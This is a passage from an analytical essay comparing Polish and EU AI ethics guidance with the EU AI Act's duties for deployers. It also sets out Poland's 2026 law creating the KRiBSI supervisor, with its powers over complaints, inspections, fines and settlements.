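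As a public body, it must also register its use of the system and may not use a system that is missing from the EU database.

Article 27 also requires the town hall to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before it first uses the system. The town hall must describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups the system may affect and what harm they could suffer. It must also set out who will oversee the system and what will happen if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. If any of these details change, it must update the assessment.

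SHERPA and the Act overlap considerably, especially on oversight and data. SHERPA adds the most at the stage before purchase. A town hall could buy the cheapest product on the market and still meet its duties under Articles 26 and 27. Under SHERPA, it would first compare suppliers' ethical practices, consult the people affected and ask whether the purpose justified using the system at all. SHERPA also includes protection for whistleblowers who report discrimination.

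SHERPA recommends only that an organisation consider an impact assessment before the final decision, while Article 27 of the Act requires public offices to carry one out. A public office could still fulfil this duty with the formalism Chojnowski fears, because the Act provides for a template questionnaire from the AI Office and lets deployers in similar cases rely on earlier assessments, including the provider's. A second town hall could copy the first one's answers without checking who applies for jobs in its own district.

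SHERPA has no inspector and no penalties. A town hall can give some of its requirements legal force by writing them into the purchase contract, as 5b recommends for custom-built systems, but they then bind the supplier, not the town hall. Only the law lets an outside authority demand documents from the town hall or punish it. Breaches of Article 26 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, but the Act's list of breaches at this level omits Article 27, which requires the assessment. Member states also decide how far fines apply to public bodies, so the penalty for skipping the assessment depends largely on national law.

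### Can principles change what people do?

In her chapter of the guide by Grupa Robocza ds. Sztucznej Inteligencji, Ewelina Bogiel presents the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt's 2019 argument that principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI. Many codes of AI ethics resemble the four classic principles of medical ethics, but Mittelstadt thinks those principles work in medicine because the profession supports them. Doctors share the aim of promoting patients' health and have a duty to defend patients' interests, even against their own institutions. Their professional norms developed over centuries, committees and professional councils apply those norms to hard cases, and doctors face sanctions for misconduct. AI developers, by contrast, come from many disciplines, often serve clients whose interests conflict with the public's, and can break an ethics code without losing the right to practise.

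This is a serious objection to a programme that starts from seven requirements. Operationalisation addresses one part of it, the lack of methods for turning principles into practice, as in the town hall above, where a named person carries out specific tasks. The Act addresses another part by attaching legal consequences to some failures, though it penalises organisations and does not create a professional licence that individuals could lose.

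The conflict of interests remains because a recruiter who wants to fill a post by Friday and an applicant who wants a fair hearing have different aims, and no requirement makes the recruiter the applicant's advocate. Chojnowski hopes internalised values will fill this gap, but the example of medicine suggests that values last when institutions support them. Bogiel concludes that principles are an important step, but that without additional means of putting them into practice they are of little use and at worst serve public relations.

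### The cost for small firms

Bogiel also notes that consulting different groups, bringing ethicists into programming teams and settling disagreements all create extra work and expense. Marzena Tyl's chapter reviews a 2021 study by Jacqui Ayling and Adriane Chapman, who found 169 frameworks for AI ethics and analysed 39 of them. Choosing a suitable tool was complicated enough to be a barrier for both buyers and developers.

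Seventy-two requirements on top of the law look excessive for a firm with twelve employees. Such a firm doesn't have several levels of management at which to appoint ethics leaders, and it may use AI only to sort customers' emails, which the Act barely regulates. According to recital 8, the Act aims to support innovation, with particular attention to small and medium-sized firms.

SHERPA allows for some of this. Many requirements apply only "whenever possible", and a system that performs harmless tasks need not be transparent. Under Requirement 4, organisations should also distinguish levels of risk and respond accordingly. A small firm could reasonably do a few things well, such as questioning its supplier and naming someone who can overrule the system. It would have to choose these itself, because Chojnowski's chapter offers no shortlist or order of priority. In the preface he expects trustworthy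 products to give European companies a competitive advantage, but he gives no evidence that customers will pay for them.

Matusiak (2026) wrote in *AI Act and European Commission Ethical Guidelines* that the voluntary Ethics Guidelines are becoming a benchmark for whether an organisation has exercised due diligence. Her claim calls for some caution because she works for the consultancy Crowe Poland. If she is right, firms will have a stronger motive to follow the Guidelines, but also to collect paper proof that they did.

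### The missing standards

Harmonised standards could ease some of this burden by turning broad legal requirements, such as an appropriate level of accuracy, into something engineers can test. Using them is voluntary, but a high-risk system that meets them benefits from a presumption of conformity under Article 40.

The presumption concerns the system, so it mainly helps the provider and does not cover the deployer's duties in Articles 26 and 27. A town hall that buys a product built to every relevant standard still has to train its recruiters and carry out its own impact assessment.

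Chojnowski cites copyright to explain why the guide leaves out standards. That is a good reason not to reproduce their contents, but a weaker one for not listing the relevant standards and their subjects. In his lecture, he names ISO standards alongside Ethics by Design as a means of operationalisation, and in his chapter on trustworthy AI, he mentions standardisation and certification among the Guidelines' own methods.

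The omission matters most where the SHERPA guide is vague. Brey and colleagues expected forthcoming IEEE and ISO standards to describe procedures against algorithmic bias in more detail than they could themselves. Under Requirement 45a, the town hall has to look for harmful bias, but the guide gives no measure or threshold for it. If the system shortlists 30% of male applicants and 24% of female applicants, officials have to decide for themselves whether that is acceptable or look for help elsewhere.

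## The Polish law on AI systems and his part in the debate

Most of Poland's law on AI supervision came into force on 11 August 2026. It sets up the Commission for the Development and Safety of Artificial Intelligence (KRiBSI) to enforce the AI Act. Chojnowski worked in an expert group at the ministry that drafted the law, but his documented work there is the ethics guide, not a commentary on the bill. It is unclear whether he, CET or the Humanites Institute commented on the bill during the public consultation, or what he thinks of the finished law. However, one set of comments from another organisation opens with a passage that reads very much like his writing.

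### From draft to law

The digital ministry opened the consultation on 16 October 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Parliament adopted Act on Artificial Intelligence Systems following Sejm's acceptance* (2026). The first draft, numbered UC71, covered only the parts of the AI Act due to apply from August 2025, and the ministry planned to legislate for the rest later. The Polish branch of the International Chamber of Commerce objected that firms could not tell whether the same inspection and penalty rules would apply to duties that took effect later. The ministry revised the bill in February 2025, and the final version covers breaches of the whole Act.

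The Sejm, the lower house, passed the bill on 11 June 2026. Two weeks later the Senate adopted 25 amendments, most of them drafting corrections, and explained them in *Uchwała w sprawie ustawy o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (Senat, 2026). The most important concerned KRiBSI's first chair, whom the Sejm appoints with the Senate's consent. The bill allowed two months for the whole procedure. Senators pointed out that the Sejm could use nearly all of that time and leave them none to consider the candidate, so they proposed giving each chamber a month. On 3 July the Sejm accepted only some of the amendments, and rejected this one.

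President Karol Nawrocki had signed the law by 24 July, when Rzeczpospolita's *Skargi na AI i piaskownice dla firm* (2026) reported that KRiBSI could start work in November. Dziennik Ustaw published the official text, *Ustawa z dnia 3 lipca 2026 r. o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (2026), three days later. The rules on complaints, inspections and fines took effect only in late October. The AI Act had required member states to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, so Poland was about a year late.

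Under the law's timetable, KRiBSI should have had a chair by 11 October and held its first meeting by 11 November. It is unconfirmed whether it met either deadline. The chair signs every inspector's authorisation, so a late appointment could delay inspections even though the powers to carry them out are now in force.

### The unsigned passage

The Polish Information Processing Society, an association of IT professionals, submitted its comments on 13 November 2024. *Formularz zgłaszania uwag dotyczący projektu ustawy o systemach sztucznej inteligencji UC_71*, the form by Andrukiewicz, Ganzha and colleagues, lists six named authors, none of them Chojnowski, along with unnamed members of the society's section on current challenges in AI.

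Its opening comment places the AI Act within the wider concept of trustworthy AI. It lists the same five groups of fundamental rights and the same seven requirements as Chojnowski's chapter in the guide. It also makes his small point about recital 27, that calling the requirements "principles" is a little misleading but listing them removes any doubt. It then discusses "AI governance", a central term in the lecture he had given a month earlier, and methods for operationalising values in design work. According to the comment, compliance without these will be superficial and consist of procedures that nobody carries out.

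Some of this resemblance is weak evidence that Chojnowski wrote the passage. Anyone who summarises the Ethics Guidelines will list the same rights and requirements, and at least one other organisation, the European Fem Institute, cited recital 27 in the consultation, to argue for gender equality. The remark about the word "principles" is better evidence because few people would think to make such a minor point. Chojnowski may have drafted the passage as an unnamed member of the section. But a colleague could have borrowed from him, or he could have borrowed from the society, since the guide came out two and a half months later. This evidence isn't enough to attribute the text to him.

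Whoever wrote it, the passage differs from his chapter in emphasis. It names society and the environment as the most important stakeholders in AI governance, because deep learning and generative AI harm people outside the transaction. It also treats the availability of suitable standards as necessary for complying with the law, whereas the guide leaves standards out.

Andrukiewicz and colleagues propose no change to the bill in their opening comment. In the 26 detailed comments that follow, they address matters from typing errors to inspection procedure, but do not ask for an ethics body or a duty to consider the Guidelines. The ministry could therefore agree with the whole opening comment without amending the bill.

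### What became of the comments

Several of the society's practical requests can be compared with the final law.

| Request in November 2024 | Final law |
|---|---|
| Protect those who follow the supervisor's interpretation of the rules | Following an individual opinion may not harm the applicant |
| Say when applicants can get their fee back | A full refund if they withdraw in time or KRiBSI misses its deadline |
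| Require the chair to have seven years' management experience | Three years |
| Pay members of the advisory council, who might otherwise be ineffective | No pay, only travel and accommodation costs |
| Reconsider which institutions have seats, since health and medicines had none | Still no seat for health or medicines |

A match does not prove that the ministry acted on this submission, since other organisations commented on the same provisions.

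The Federation of Polish Entrepreneurs, for instance, was mainly worried about KRiBSI's power over firms. It objected to a 14-day deadline for paying fines and wanted appeals to suspend payment. A fine is now due 30 days after the decision becomes final, and an appeal suspends payment. The federation also wanted to stop KRiBSI from interpreting the Act, arguing that national interpretations could diverge from the EU's, but it did not succeed. Two civil society organisations, Centrum Cyfrowe and Instrat, welcomed KRiBSI but worried about its make-up, while the Polish Chamber of Commerce rejected the draft.

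These disputes were about who supervises AI and how much supervision costs. Chojnowski asks whether organisations will take the purpose of the rules seriously, which is hard to address with an amendment.

### Who sits on KRiBSI

KRiBSI's seven members are a chair, two deputies and four people chosen by other regulators (the competition and consumer authority, the financial supervisor, the broadcasting council and the telecommunications regulator). The chair must have a significant record in AI and can serve at most two five-year terms. The chair appoints the deputies after an open competition.

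Decisions require a simple majority with at least five members present. If only two outside members attend, the chair and deputies can therefore outvote them, but all four outside members can outvote the chair and deputies if they attend and vote together.

The worry about KRiBSI's make-up has some basis in the final text, because none of the four outside seats belongs to an institution whose main job is protecting fundamental rights. The data protection authority has no seat, although it helps select the deputies and advises on personal data in test projects. The 2024 draft gave roles to the Commissioner for Human Rights and the Children's Ombudsman, which Andrukiewicz and colleagues questioned because they could not see why these two were chosen. In the final version, the two can only nominate candidates for the advisory council. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights under Article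 77 of the AI Act may attend KRiBSI's meetings without a vote and ask it to open an inspection or a case.

KRiBSI also has no office of its own. The digital ministry provides its staff, including the inspectors, and its spending comes under a statutory limit of 23.74 million zlotys for 2027, which the minister monitors. The law declares the members and staff independent in their work, but an inspector checking a government department's AI system would work for another department, or for the same one if the digital ministry were under inspection.

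### Complaints, inspections and fines

Anyone can complain to KRiBSI about a suspected breach, describing the system and the facts. A rejected job applicant could do so without a lawyer. However, only those against whom KRiBSI opens proceedings are parties to them, so complaining would not by itself make the applicant a party. The right to complain is therefore a limited form of the redress that the Ethics Guidelines call for.

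Inspections are normally remote and come with at least seven days' notice. Inspectors can demand documents, emails, explanations and access to IT systems. If KRiBSI suspects harm to life, health, safety or fundamental rights, it can send inspectors to the premises, in some cases without the usual notice. If they find problems, KRiBSI first issues recommendations, normally with at least 30 days to comply, and can open a formal case if the organisation does nothing. It can order an immediate halt to a system that poses a direct risk, and anyone who ignores the order faces a fine or restriction of liberty.

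An organisation that is unsure how the law applies to it can also ask for an individual opinion. It pays 150 zlotys, describes its situation and sets out its own legal view. The town hall from the earlier example could ask whether a particular recruitment tool counts as high-risk. KRiBSI has 30 days to reply, or 60 in complicated cases, and if it misses the deadline, the applicant's view becomes the official opinion. This protects firms from a slow regulator, but a well-advised company could also get a generous reading of the Act because KRiBSI did not answer in time. KRiBSI can correct a wrong opinion later, unless the opinion has had or may have irreversible effects.

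Smaller firms can join a regulatory sandbox free of charge for six to twelve months. Afterwards, they can ask for an opinion on the system they tested and are exempt from the fee.

Dziennik Ustaw refers to the AI Act for the cases in which fines apply and their amounts. It contains no exemption or lower ceiling for public offices, so a town hall appears to face the same maximum fines as a company. It also does not close the Act's gap on fundamental rights impact assessments. KRiBSI could order a town hall to carry out a missing assessment but, on a plain reading, could not fine the town hall for having skipped it.

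Organisations that cooperate can settle. A settlement normally cuts the fine by 20% to 70%, or by 30% to 90% if the organisation reported itself, and in exceptional circumstances KRiBSI can waive the penalty altogether. The law rules out a settlement when the breach led to death or serious injury, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious harm to property or the environment. These are three of the four kinds of serious incident defined in the AI Act. The fourth, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, does not prevent a settlement. The reason may be practical, since much of what KRiBSI investigates could involve rights in some way. But allowing settlements in these cases fits badly with the view, which Chojnowski shares, that the whole system rests on fundamental rights.

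### The advisory council and Sroka's proposal

GRAI's guide also made recommendations to central government, the most important of which was to set up a Central AI Ethics Council. These recommendations come from Robert Sroka's chapter, not Chojnowski's.

The law's nearest equivalent to such a council is the Social Council on Artificial Intelligence, which advises KRiBSI. It has 9 to 15 members, whom KRiBSI selects for two-year terms. Local government, ombudsmen, trade unions, employers, business chambers, universities and civil society organisations can nominate candidates. A registered foundation or association working on AI or human rights qualifies, so an institute like the one behind CET could probably nominate someone.

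The council can give opinions on its own initiative, which KRiBSI must publish but need not follow. It can also ask KRiBSI to open a case, and it can ask the Sejm to dismiss KRiBSI's chair for breaching the rules on outside work or conflicts of interest.

That gives it more influence than a ceremonial body, but ethics is not its stated purpose. Members need knowledge and experience of AI, and the law lists computing, cybersecurity, data protection, technology law and human rights as examples. An ethicist could join, though no seat is reserved for one. The council also advises a market supervisor, so it might never consider whether a ministry should use AI for a particular purpose at all if the use is legal.

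Article 102 of the Polish law comes closer to Chojnowski's own work. It has the digital minister recommend best practices for using AI, in order to carry out Article 95 of the AI Act. Article 95 deals with voluntary codes of conduct and names the EU's ethical guidelines among their possible contents. The minister can pay research institutes to draft the recommendations. GRAI's guide predates the law and is not one of these recommendations, but much of its material would suit them. The recommendations would be voluntary, so they would still depend on organisations wanting to do more than the law requires.

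### What applies now

Under the 2024 text of the AI Act, the duties for the high-risk uses in Annex III, such as recruitment, were to start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. The EU changed this timetable with an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, Parlament Europejski i Rada's *Akt zbiorczy prawa cyfrowego dotyczący AI* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The version in the EU's official journal, Dziennik Urzędowy Unii Europejskiej (2026), attributes the unexpectedly heavy burden of compliance to delays in standards and in national supervision and conformity assessment. Poland was one of the countries with delays at national level.

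In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the Annex III duties until 2 December 2027 at the latest, and those for regulated products until 2 August 2028. The binding dates for Polish offices and firms are those in the amended Article 113 of the Act, not those in the proposal or the 2024 text.

| Starting date | What applies | What it means in practice |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The AI Act's original bans | Organisations must not use prohibited systems, such as emotion recognition at work outside the exceptions |
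| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models | Model providers must inform downstream companies and have a copyright policy |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules | People must know when they are talking to a chatbot, and AI-generated content needs labelling |
| 11 August 2026 | Most of the Polish law | The state can set up KRiBSI and the sandbox |
| Late October 2026 | Polish rules on opinions, complaints, inspections and fines | Organisations may have to answer complaints and cooperate with inspectors |
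| Dates in the amended Article 113 | High-risk duties | Providers need conformity assessments; deployers must arrange oversight and, in some cases, a rights assessment |

Because of the postponement, the town hall that wants to rank job applicants does not have to comply with Articles 26 and 27 yet. Data protection and employment law still apply, but most of what Chojnowski recommends is voluntary for now. The delay is therefore a fair test of his concern about formal compliance, because an office that wants only to meet the Act's formal requirements has little reason to examine its software before the new deadline. Waiting is a practical risk, however, because if the system turns out to disadvantage women or older applicants, the town hall may have to replace software it has only just bought, and some people will already have lost a job they should have had.
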